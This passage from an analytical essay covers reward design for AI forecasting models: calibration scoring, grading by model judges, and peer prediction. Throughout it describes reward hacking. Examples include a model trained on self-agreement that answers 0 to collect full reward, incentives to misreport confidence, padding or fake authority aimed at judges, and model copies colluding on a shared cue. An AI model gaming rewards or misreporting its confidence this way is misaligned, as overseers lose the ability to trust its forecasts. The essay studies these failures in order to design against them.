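| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 |
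| Correctness plus Brier | No | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| Correctness plus Brier | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 |

The reward improved calibration far more than the instruction did, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with both terms had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. An error of 0.21 is still large, since it means that confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 21 points. When the model answered the same question several times, its confidences in incompatible answers also tended to add up to more than 1.

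### Later versions of the reward

Adding the Brier term may reduce accuracy more on hard problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems. It solved 40.0% after training on correctness alone and 32.8% with the Brier term added. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems, and across five sets of problems the gap was less than one point.

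Ma and colleagues instead apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence. Training then can't reinforce a bad answer just because it is easy to give an accurate confidence for. Across the five sets, the model trained this way solved 60.8% of the problems, compared with 56.5% for the model trained on the combined reward, and its calibration was slightly better.

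Forecasters could use this separation, but not the rest of the reward. Ma and colleagues penalise the absolute gap between confidence and correctness instead of the squared gap. On a single outcome, this penalty isn't proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.

They reduce this by measuring part of the gap against the model's average success over several attempts at the same problem. In mathematics, that average estimates the model's chance of solving the problem. On a forecasting question, every attempt faces the same single outcome, so the average is only the share of attempts that chose the answer that turned out to be right.

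In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model for two ratings, one for its answer and one for its reasoning. They add two penalties to a reward for correctness plus Brier. If the answer is right, the model loses 0.4 times the squared gap between its ratings. If the answer is wrong, it loses 0.15 times the square of its reasoning rating. On familiar mathematics problems, the penalties reduced calibration error from 0.22 to 0.18 and raised accuracy from 54.8% to 56.5%. On other kinds of questions, calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.16.

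The penalties also give the model a slight incentive to misreport its confidence. A model that believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.67 for the answer and 0.58 for the reasoning. The reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so the best reasoning rating depends only on the chance that the answer is right.

Without the penalty on right answers, stating 0.70 for the answer is optimal again. Lee and Lee also tested this version, and it had the lowest calibration error on the unfamiliar questions, 0.15. However, a model would score best under it by rating its reasoning 0 on every question, so a reader should ignore that rating.

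### Why one outcome can't test how firm a probability is

Suppose two forecasters both give a new drug a 60% chance of approval. One, the firm forecaster, is certain that the chance is 60%, because regulators have approved 60% of a long series of similar drugs. The other, the divided forecaster, thinks the chance is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, depending on trial results it hasn't seen. A user would like to know which forecaster a 60% came from, since the trial results could soon move the divided forecaster's estimate to 30% or 90%.

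No payment based on the approval decision can reveal whether a forecaster is firm or divided, for the same reason that outcomes couldn't distinguish between the two stories about layoffs and share prices. If a rating pays A for approval and R for rejection, the firm forecaster expects 0.6A + 0.4R. The divided forecaster expects 0.3A + 0.7R in one case and 0.9A + 0.1R in the other, which also averages 0.6A + 0.4R. Any rating that raises the firm forecaster's expected payment therefore raises the divided forecaster's by the same amount.

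Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this problem for models that predict a distribution over possible probabilities. They conclude that no strictly proper scoring rule seems to exist for such predictions, because nobody observes the probability itself, so a belief about it has to be scored against an outcome.

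In their formal theorem, they go further and claim that, under certain conditions, not even a proper rule exists. This is too strong as stated, because the Brier reward on the average probability, which is 0.6 for both forecasters here, meets the first of those conditions and is proper. It ignores the rating, so rating honestly neither raises nor lowers the reward.

A bonus for high confidence therefore yields no information. If "high" earns 0.01 more than "moderate", both forecasters will claim high confidence, and training will teach a model to claim it on every question.

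Penalizing overconfidence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the forecaster earns 0.2 plus the Brier reward, and a "high" rating doubles the total, including any loss. If the forecaster's belief is q, a "high" rating raises its expected reward only when q(1 − q) is below 0.2, which happens when q is above about 0.72 or below about 0.28. Neither drug forecaster would choose "high". The forecaster still reports its probability honestly, but the reader learns from the rating only that the probability is extreme.

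### What a designer can score instead

Outcomes that depend on the same unknown chance can distinguish the two forecasters. Suppose a second drug depends on the same trial results. The firm forecaster gives each drug a separate chance of 0.6, while the divided forecaster thinks the chance is either 0.3 for both drugs or 0.9 for both.

| Approvals | Firm forecaster | Divided forecaster |
|---|---|---|
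| Both drugs | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| One drug | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Neither drug | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The designer can ask for these three probabilities and pay the log score. If the divided forecaster submitted the firm forecaster's numbers, it would lose 0.071 on average, almost as much as by reporting 0.50 for an event it considers 70% likely. The difference would be obvious with ten such drugs, because the firm forecaster expects about six approvals and the divided forecaster expects about three or about nine. But few forecasting questions come in such groups. Outcomes can also be correlated for other reasons, such as a change in the regulator's policy, so the numbers don't measure firmness alone.

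A user may care more about whether the forecast will change. The designer can ask for the expected squared change in the probability over the next month and later compare the answer with the actual squared change. If the trial results come out within the month, the divided forecaster's probability will move up or down by 0.3, so it should answer 0.09. The firm forecaster should answer 0. Under the Brier reward, this number also equals the value of the month's evidence, so it helps the user decide whether to wait.

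The forecaster can game this if it controls both forecasts. If it predicted no change, it gains by ignoring new evidence. The later forecast should therefore come from a separate run of the model, which sees the new evidence but not the earlier record and earns only the Brier reward.

Even then, the forecaster may shift its first report to make the change easier to predict. Suppose it expects its later forecast to be 0.5 with probability 0.75 and 0.9 with probability 0.25. Its honest forecast is 0.60, but if it reports 0.70, the later forecast will differ by exactly 0.2, whether it goes up or down. If the forecaster also predicts the squared change, and the designer subtracts the squared error of that prediction from the reward with the same weight as the Brier score, the best first report is 0.61.

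Asking about fixed levels removes this incentive. The designer asks for the chance that next month's forecast will be above 80% and the chance that it will be below 40%, and gives the Brier reward for each answer. The forecaster's first report doesn't affect either answer. The firm forecaster says 0% to both, and the divided forecaster says 50% to both.

The designer can ask the same questions about a better-informed forecast, such as the Metaculus Pros' median or a market price shortly before the question resolves. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) similarly uses changes in a human crowd's forecasts as a standard for how a model should revise its own. The better-informed forecast could still be wrong, so the designer should score the main probability against the outcome. The people making that forecast shouldn't see the AI's, because the AI could then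 influence the number it is trying to predict.

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on human forecasts for this purpose. It takes a question and another model's probability, and returns a range of plausible probabilities. The average is a corrected forecast, and the width measures uncertainty. The model couldn't learn the width from outcomes alone, for the reason the drug example shows, so Dai and colleagues also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus. For Polymarket questions, they used the spread of market prices over time.

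The corrected forecasts scored better. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average Brier reward rose from −0.146 to −0.125, though training on outcomes alone achieved most of that gain, reaching −0.128. The width is harder to interpret because it imitates disagreement between people on one site and price movements on the other. People who have all read the same misleading article could agree closely on a probability, then revise it sharply after the next day's news.

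### What current ratings tell a reader

Some systems ask for a confidence rating but don't reward it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that, as it searches, updates a record of its probability, its confidence level, the evidence on each side and the open questions. The agent submits only the probability, so it has no incentive to inflate the confidence level.

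Murphy runs the agent five times on each question and averages the forecasts. On one question, the standard deviation between runs was 20 percentage points. This spread is an imperfect measure of firmness because it also depends on how the agent works. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the running record reduced the average spread on the same prediction-market questions from 9.4 points to 3.0. Murphy also tried moving the average forecast closer to 50% when the runs disagreed, but the best setting in tuning was no adjustment.

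Researchers have also asked models to rate their own confidence, then checked whether the ratings track accuracy. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, along with an overall confidence rating. From the least to the most confident group of forecasts, the share of correct predictions rose from 49.8% to 73.1%, and the average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.620 to 0.423. Giving each result a one-third chance would have scored 0.667, only a little worse than the least confident forecasts. The ratings were clearly informative, but the probabilities must already have contained some of that information, since a model will be more confident about a match between a strong team and a weak one.

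A confidence rating is more useful when the forecast is a single number with no probability attached. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B predict the scores that AI systems would get in published experiments. The two models' errors tended to be smaller when their stated confidence was higher. The rating was the only indication of how far off a prediction might be, though the study doesn't show that the ratings were calibrated.

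Dai and colleagues got a less encouraging result on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, where the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which forecasts would have large errors. The spread of repeated forecasts was a better guide, and the width of the trained model's range was better still. The trained model did well partly because its formula tends to give narrower ranges to probabilities near 0 or 1, where forecasts usually have smaller errors anyway. A probe that reads a model's internal activations can also beat the model's stated confidence.

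These comparisons with accuracy don't test firmness. Both drug forecasters expect a Brier reward of −0.24, so among calibrated forecasts of 60%, the firm ones will score no better on average than the others. If highly rated forecasts of 60% do score better, some of the probabilities are probably miscalibrated. To test whether a rating measures firmness, a designer can take all the forecasts between 55% and 65%, have separate runs of the model forecast the same questions a month later, and check whether the highly rated forecasts moved less.

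## How graders of reasons go wrong, and why length pays

Most of a written rationale can't be scored against an outcome, so a person or a model has to judge it. The judge of the 62% forecast for China's youth unemployment sees the text, perhaps the probability, and whatever it can look up. The judge doesn't see the evidence the forecaster left out, the searches it skipped, or whether the stated reason produced the 62%. The forecaster could write two fluent paragraphs about graduate hiring after an hour of research or after none.

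Forecasters therefore gain by moving effort to what the judge can see. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for workers with several tasks, some harder to measure than others. In one example, critics of a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores expected teachers to neglect creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. In the main version of the model, the burden of work depends only on a worker's total effort, so a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others.

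Suppose a forecaster has an hour to divide between research and writing. Research for h hours raises its expected Brier reward by 0.10√h, and writing for the rest of the hour earns a grade of √(1 − h), with weight λ. At the best split, another minute is worth the same in either use, which gives

writing time / research time = (λ / 0.10)²

| Weight λ | Research | Writing | Brier gain from research |
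|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 0 minutes | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.089 |
| 0.10 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.071 |
| 0.20 | 12 minutes | 48 minutes | 0.045 |

The grade here doesn't depend on the reported probability, so the forecaster still reports honestly. But when λ is 0.10, the forecaster loses 0.029 of expected Brier reward, the same loss as from reporting a probability 17 percentage points from its belief. For a language model, the limited resource might be searches or computing time instead of minutes.

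Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives for competing tasks should be, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work is easy to measure. Metaculus requires bots to post rationales but doesn't grade them, which works like a fixed wage for writing.

They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A designer could reward one model only for accuracy and have a second write the explanation. Grading the explanation then couldn't draw the first model's effort away from the forecast, but the second model might have to guess why the first chose 62%.

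### Which reasons go with accurate forecasts

A judge would do less harm if only good forecasting produced the features it rewarded. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, looked for such features in a forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They took each forecaster's first rationale on each question and excluded any under ten words, which left 55,463 rationales on 368 yes-or-no questions. Half of these had 35 words or fewer.

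OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored every rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns of reasoning. The researchers expected some patterns, such as using past frequencies or considering how much time was left, to accompany accurate forecasts, and others, such as oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling, to accompany inaccurate ones. They then used a regression to combine the pattern scores into a single score, which they tested on data not used to fit it.

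They measured each forecast's accuracy against the median of up to eleven earlier forecasts on the same question. The score correlated with accuracy at .19, compared with .06 for older methods of text analysis. For forecasters who had written rationales on at least ten questions in a season, average score correlated with accuracy at .51, compared with .39 for the older methods.

The correlation is higher for forecasters largely because the luck in single outcomes averages out. For single forecasts, a correlation of .19 means the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

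The score was much better at identifying weak forecasts than the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. The lowest group did worse than the earlier forecasters' median by an average of 0.13 in Brier reward, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy rose by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A judge with this score could reasonably warn a reader about the worst rationales, but would have little basis for rewarding an excellent one more than an average one.

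GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes of these old questions, which would have let it grade with hindsight. To test this, the researchers applied the same scoring formula to 42,809 rationales from a separate study whose questions resolved in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to .16 for forecasts and .46 for forecasters.

The tournament didn't reward forecasters for using these sixty patterns, so the results don't show whether the patterns would still predict accuracy if it had. Karvetski and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and propose using the patterns to screen judgments. They also call for an experiment that links training, the patterns and accuracy.

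They report one partial test. The tournament had randomly assigned some newcomers to a short course in probability. Those who took it used more statistics and facts in their rationales and wrote an average of 42.5 words, compared with 29.0 for those who didn't, but over three seasons the two groups were almost equally accurate. The course therefore improved the markers without detectably improving the forecasts. Rewarding the markers could easily do the same, and it would give forecasters a stronger reason to imitate good reasoning than the course did.

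### Readers reward length

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale, without seeing the probabilities. The table compares their ratings with the model's scores. It also includes the newer study, in which participants rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts.

| Correlation with accuracy | Model's score | Human ratings |
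|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, tournament | .23 | .07 |
| Forecasters, tournament | .50 | .40 |
| Single forecasts, newer study | .16 | .19 |
| Forecasters, newer study | .46 | .33 |

The human ratings had some value, and for single forecasts in the newer study they did slightly better than the model. But they correlated strongly with the rationale's length (measured by the square root of its word count), at .62 in the tournament and .53 in the newer study. In the tournament, length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast.

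Longer rationales tended to come from somewhat better forecasters, with a correlation of .24 in the tournament. A rater who prefers length therefore relies on a weak sign of diligence. That sign would disappear if every forecaster earned a bonus for longer text, since a language model can write more without doing more research.

The raters also overlooked overconfidence. Karvetski and colleagues used the same patterns, plus length, to predict accuracy in one regression and ratings in another. Extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of poor accuracy but had almost no effect on ratings, which length predicted best. The raters didn't agree closely with each other either. The average correlation between two raters was only .33.

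### Holding forecasters accountable for their reasoning

These ratings were part of a ten-month experiment that did reward reasoning. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned forecasters in that last season to three groups. One group was accountable only for accuracy, another only for its forecasting process, and the third for both equally. All three had the same training in good forecasting practice.

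Half of the process score came from the ratings. The other half came from how often forecasters updated their forecasts and how many hyperlinks they included, news links they clicked and comments they wrote. Chang and colleagues chose these measures because the measures had predicted accuracy over the previous three years. Forecasters knew roughly how the scoring worked but not which activities it measured.

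The group accountable for accuracy made the best forecasts. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the Brier rewards, converted to the scale used here, were −0.139 for the accuracy group, −0.149 for the mixed group and −0.165 for the process group. Individual forecasters in the process group were also slightly less accurate than those in the accuracy group, mainly on questions that opened later in the season. Individuals in the mixed group did about as well as those in the accuracy group.

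In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate. Yet the group rewarded for good practice forecast worst, so a practice can predict accuracy without being a good substitute for it in a reward. The experiment doesn't show that rewarding good practice made the forecasts worse, because that group also lacked the incentive to be accurate. The mixed group's results suggest that rewarding reasoning reduces accuracy only slightly when accuracy still determines half the reward.

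The process reward did help readers. Comments from the process group led readers to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the accuracy group. Those changes usually improved the readers' forecasts, by about the same amount whichever group wrote the comment. Rewarding the process therefore made comments more persuasive, although their advice was no better.

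### Why extra evidence can weaken a forecast

Having to justify a forecast can also change what the forecaster believes. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict another student's grade average from the hours he studied each week. Some participants also read irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. Half the participants expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview, and the rest answered anonymously.

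The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, the typical grade average.

| Information | Expected an interview | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Study hours and more relevant facts | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Irrelevant facts pulled both groups' predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The pull was much stronger among students who expected an interview. When the extra facts were relevant, these students made bolder predictions than the others, so they weren't just being cautious. They tried to use every fact, and one of them treated cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and therefore of poor grades.

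A judge who rewards thorough coverage could give an AI forecaster a similar reason to find a use for every page it read. If this pulled a well-founded belief of 0.90 down to 0.70, the forecaster would lose 0.04 of expected Brier reward. The test for honest reporting wouldn't reveal the problem, because the forecaster would be reporting its new belief honestly. A designer could check for this by adding irrelevant facts to the forecaster's evidence and comparing how much its forecasts change with and without a reward for coverage.

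Tetlock and Boettger point out that the students may have reasonably assumed that the experimenters included each fact for a reason. The finding may also not hold for professionals. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) notes that earlier studies found the dilution effect in auditors, but found that holding them accountable did not change its size.

Accountability can also improve judgment. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite research in which it made probability estimates better calibrated. But many forecasting questions are politically charged and involve a large element of chance, and a dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally didn't help on tasks with either feature and sometimes made performance worse.

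### What sways a model judge

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges on a standard set of chat questions and found very little bias towards longer answers, about a tenth of the effect in studies of models from 2023. It warns that the result may not hold for other rubrics or tasks.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger differences between models. When the longer of two answers contained filler, three of the five judges preferred it, a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. A judge that favors complete answers may not favor padding, so a designer has to test for the two separately.

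Signs of authority, such as an invented reference, may be a more persistent problem than length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language-model judges from 2026. None was biased in one version of its length test, but all five were in a second version, which lengthened the better answer. In the equivalent authority tests, three were biased in the first version and all five in the second. Across all twelve of the paper's tests, the typical 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o.

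The same paper tested eight decision models, which return a verdict in a fixed format, and found that the emotional tone of an answer biased all eight. Emotional tone differs from confident tone, so a designer worried about overconfident rationales would need to test the effect of confident tone separately.

Labels can influence a judge too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and answers with recent dates over those with older ones. Swapping the dates on two answers shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points on one dataset and Gemini's by 4. A forecaster might similarly score better by attributing its own guess to "analysts", just as a long list of citations raised scores from the simple preference model in Naboulsi's study.

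None of these measurements used forecasting rationales or a model being trained against the judge. Such training could make a small bias matter more. A designer can measure the risk by taking fifty rationales, adding a true but irrelevant paragraph to each, and having the judge grade both versions. If the padding raises the average grade by 0.10 and λ is 0.05, it adds 0.005 to the reward. Research that moves a belief up or down by seven percentage points adds about the same amount.

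### Remedies and their costs

A length cap limits padding, but forecasters will tend to write up to the cap. A limit of 150 words would be generous by the tournament's standards, yet too short for some complicated questions. The designer could instead grade only a short summary and let the forecaster add details in an ungraded appendix. Even then, the forecaster could cram the summary with facts. In the tournament, the use of facts correlated at .64 with human ratings, but it added little to predictions of accuracy once the regression included length and the other patterns.

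A judge that can't see the probability can't directly reward bold numbers, but it also can't detect when a rationale supports Yes beside a forecast of 10%. In Karvetski and colleagues' regressions, a match between the text and the probability was the strongest positive predictor of accuracy, and GPT-4o had to see the probability to score that match. A separate check could look for mismatches, but if the judge also preferred decisive text, the check would restore the incentive to report a bolder probability. Asking forecasters to make the case for each outcome reduces that risk, as it does for citations and mechanisms.

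Deducting points only for serious faults suits a judge that is better at spotting weak rationales than at ranking good ones. These faults might include inventing facts, misreading the question and giving no evidence. Padding then adds no points and creates more chances to make a mistake. But forecasters also have no reason to improve an acceptable rationale, and they may write as little as possible unless the designer requires specific content.

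Some faults are unsafe to penalise even though they predict inaccuracy. Suppose the judge treats extreme confidence as a fault and deducts 0.01 from the score of any forecast above 95%. The deduction works like a pass-or-fail gate, and a forecaster whose belief is above 95% does best by reporting exactly 95%.

A judge may also report a fault too often when it checks for that fault alone. When GPT-4o checked 500 rationales only for a mismatch with the probability, it reported a clear mismatch in 497 of them. It didn't do this when it scored that pattern together with 59 others. Before deducting any points, a designer should test the judge on rationales that people have already checked and found sound.

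Basing the bonus on a forecaster's average grade over many questions reduces the effect of luck and the judge's random errors. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, so a forecaster that pads every rationale still gains. It also requires enough questions for a reliable average, and by then the designer may have a better measure in the forecaster's past accuracy. In a comparison across seasons, forecasters' current accuracy correlated at .70 with their accuracy in the previous season and at .55 with the model's scores of their current rationales. The average grade is therefore most useful for forecasters who don't yet have a track record.

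An average is also harder to use in training, because it can't show which rationales to reinforce. A developer could instead use it to choose between finished versions of a model. But the correlation of .51 came from people who differed widely in skill and effort, so it may be much lower for versions of the same model.

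## How to pay for reasons that nobody can check

A grader who can't tell true reasons from plausible ones rewards reasons for being plausible, whether or not they are true. Economists and computer scientists have worked out two ways to reward a reason without asking anyone to judge how good it looks. Under peer prediction, a forecaster gets a higher reward if its reason helps to predict the reasons other forecasters give. Under reader scoring, it gets a higher reward if its explanation improves someone else's forecast. Only peer prediction works on questions that never resolve, because reader scoring needs an outcome to measure the improvement.

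### Paying for agreement

Suppose a designer asks several AI forecasters about a hundred economic indicators, including China's youth unemployment. Each forecaster must give a probability and say whether the latest change came mainly from demand or supply. For youth unemployment, "demand" means employers are hiring less, and "supply" means more graduates are looking for work. Economists could argue about the right answer for years, so the designer has nothing to score the forecasters' explanations against.

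In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed scoring each person's answer against another person's. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains and extends this method. Suppose half of all honest answers are "demand", and two honest forecasters agree 80% of the time. When forecaster A answers "demand", the designer calculates that forecaster B has an 80% chance of saying the same, and pays A the Brier reward for that prediction.

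If both are honest, A expects to earn −0.16. If A's research points to demand but A answers "supply", the designer gives B only a 20% chance of saying "demand", and A expects to earn −0.52. A therefore earns more by being honest, as long as B is honest too. But if B says "demand" every time, A does best by copying it. Each then earns −0.04, more than when both are honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is one stable outcome among many, and that forecasters can earn at least as much in uninformative ones.

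The designer also has to know the 80% in advance. Drazen Prelec showed in 2004 how to avoid this by having each participant predict the others' answers as well as giving its own. His guarantee needs an unlimited number of participants, but Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later found a version for small groups. Suppose B predicts a 60% chance that another forecaster will answer "demand". The designer raises that number to 100% if A answers "demand" and lowers it to 20% if A answers "supply". The designer then scores the adjusted number against the answer of a third forecaster, C, and gives A the resulting Brier reward.

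Since 60% is halfway between 20% and 100%, A does best by answering "demand" whenever it thinks C is more than 60% likely to answer "demand". Evidence for demand should push A's estimate above B's, and evidence for supply should push it below, so the honest answer earns the highest expected reward.

Other researchers avoided the need for predictions by using many questions. In the simplest version, from Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, A earns a point if it agrees with B on the same question and loses a point if its answer to one question matches B's answer to a different one.

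| How both forecasters answer | Agree on the same question | Agree across questions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest judgement | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always "demand" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A cue in the question's wording | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The subtraction makes a constant answer worthless, but it doesn't stop forecasters from using a shared cue. Suppose half the questions ask whether a figure will be above some level and half whether it will be below. If both forecasters answer "demand" to every "above" and "supply" to every "below", they agree on every question and earn 0.5 without doing any research.

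*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this problem for students who grade each other's essays. The students can all grade an essay by its length or its number of grammatical mistakes instead of judging it carefully. Gao and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee honesty the highest reward if it uses only the participants' reports and has no prior information about how their observations are related. Such a method can't distinguish a careful judgement from a shared cue, such as length, so it may reward the cue more. When careful judgement also takes effort, there are always cases in which everyone would be better off using the cue.

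### Why copies of one model are a bad jury

If one forecaster switches to the cue while the others stay honest, its reward falls from 0.3 to 0, because its answers match theirs 50% of the time both on the same question and across different questions. This gives some protection when the forecasters are independent people, who would have to coordinate to switch together. Copies of one model can switch together without coordinating, because they process the question in the same way and training changes all of them at once.

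Suppose each copy uses the cue on a share x of questions, chosen at random, and judges honestly on the rest. A cue-based answer earns 0.5x on average and an honest one earns 0.3(1 − x). Honest answers earn more when x is below 37.5%, so training reduces the use of the cue. Above that threshold, cue-based answers earn more and training spreads the cue to every question. In practice the copies would tend to use the cue on the same questions, which raises its reward and lowers the threshold.

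Models trained to agree with themselves have learned even cruder tricks. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that was rewarded when its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own attempts. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its attempts gave the same answer, so it received full reward. Subtracting agreement across questions would have removed that reward, but not the reward for a cue that varies between questions.

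In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a similar reward led to a sudden drop in accuracy on questions outside the training set. Accuracy didn't drop this way when the researchers trained only on the easiest questions, probably because the model's attempts at those already agreed and it had little left to learn from the reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when this kind of training works.

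Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

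Shared errors raise the payment for agreement. Suppose two forecasters are each right about demand and supply 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions and earn 0.18. If they make the same errors, they always agree and earn 0.5, although neither is more accurate.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the human figures come from other questions and some of the correlation comes from the outcome itself. For example, two sensible forecasts of 10% are both badly wrong if the event happens. But *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found that leading models' predictions on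 Metaculus questions were highly correlated. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to the combined forecasts because it differed more from the rest.

A designer can therefore choose peers that differ from one another, or give each one different articles to read. Xu and colleagues cite research in which separate evidence led models to revise their forecasts more and kept them from herding. Different articles wouldn't remove a cue in the question, since every peer still reads the question.

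### Subtracting the cue, or checking a few answers

A designer who can reproduce the cue can stop paying for it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for catching paid workers who copy their answers from a language model. The designer also has a language model answer the questions, then compares workers' agreement on the same question with their agreement across different questions, using only questions to which the designer's model gave the same answer.

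Suppose the designer's model bases its answers on the "above" or "below" cue. On questions where its answer is "demand", forecasters who use the cue also answer "demand" every time. They agree 100% of the time both on the same question and across questions, so they earn nothing. Honest forecasters still agree 80% of the time on the same question and 50% across questions, so they earn 0.3.

This depends on how often the designer's model matches the cue. If it does so on a fraction a of questions, cue users earn 2a(1 − a). They earn 0.18 when a is 90%, but at 80% they earn 0.32 and again beat the honest forecasters. Zhang and colleagues found that separate answers from one model remained correlated even after this correction, so copying will probably still earn some reward.

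The test mixed real workers' labels with labels from simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. On judgements of which chatbot answer was better, a randomly chosen worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% under the ordinary multi-question method. On labels for hateful comments, the rate rose only from 84% to 85%. The method also assumes that cheaters don't do the work first and then blend their own answers with the model's.

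An AI forecaster's honest answer also comes from a language model, so subtracting everything a language model would produce could remove the useful part. The designer could instead subtract only what a copy of the model produces when it is given just the question and does no research. Forecasters would then earn the reward for what their research added.

The alternative is to check a few answers. Suppose a trusted analyst can study some of the hundred questions, and an honest forecaster agrees with the analyst as often as with another honest forecaster. A checked answer then earns 0.3 on average if it is honest and 0 if it comes from the cue. Let honest research cost 0.03 per question. The designer still has to decide how to pay for the unchecked answers:

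- **A fixed amount.** If the analyst checks a share c of the questions, honest research gains 0.3c and costs 0.03. Checking 10% is enough, whatever the other forecasters do.
- **Peer prediction.** If everyone is honest, each earns 0.27 after costs. If everyone uses the cue, each earns 0.5(1 − c). Honesty pays the group better only if the analyst checks at least 46%.

Gao and colleagues prove that fixed pay needs no more checks than any peer prediction method they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how answers are related. For some of these methods, the proof requires a symmetric scoring rule. They had also used fixed pay with spot checks for three years in a large class. Their comparison concerns the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid behaviour for the group. Peer prediction may need no checks if forecasters would settle on honesty anyway, but experiments with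 people have had mixed results, and in one, participants colluded on uninformative answers.

The analyst can make mistakes, but their judgments have to be more informative than the cue. The usual weakness of relying on a judge still applies, because forecasters learn to predict the analyst's judgments, including any fixed bias.

### Peer prediction for written reasons

Counting agreements doesn't work for written reasoning, because two paragraphs almost never match word for word. Lu and colleagues use a language model to calculate how much one reviewer's text changes the probability of another's. If reviewer B writes that hiring subsidies expire in August, the model might give that sentence a probability of 1% without reviewer A's rationale and 8% with it. A then gains the natural logarithm of the ratio, ln 8, or about 2.1.

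A could get much of this reward by repeating what everyone knows. Lu and colleagues also tried giving the model a synopsis first to prevent this. If the synopsis already mentions the subsidies, A's rationale doesn't make B's sentence any more probable, so A gains nothing by repeating the fact. They also had a model rewrite all the texts in a standard format so that similar writing styles wouldn't count as agreement.

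They prove that careful, honest reporting is close to optimal if the other reviewer is careful and honest and the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. Their main test used reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, before reviewers commonly used language models. They replaced one human review with one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and checked whether the score fell. The shares below follow from the averages and spreads they report, assuming the differences are roughly bell-shaped.

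| Replacement | Average fall in score | Human review scores higher | Average fall, with synopsis | Human review scores higher, with synopsis |
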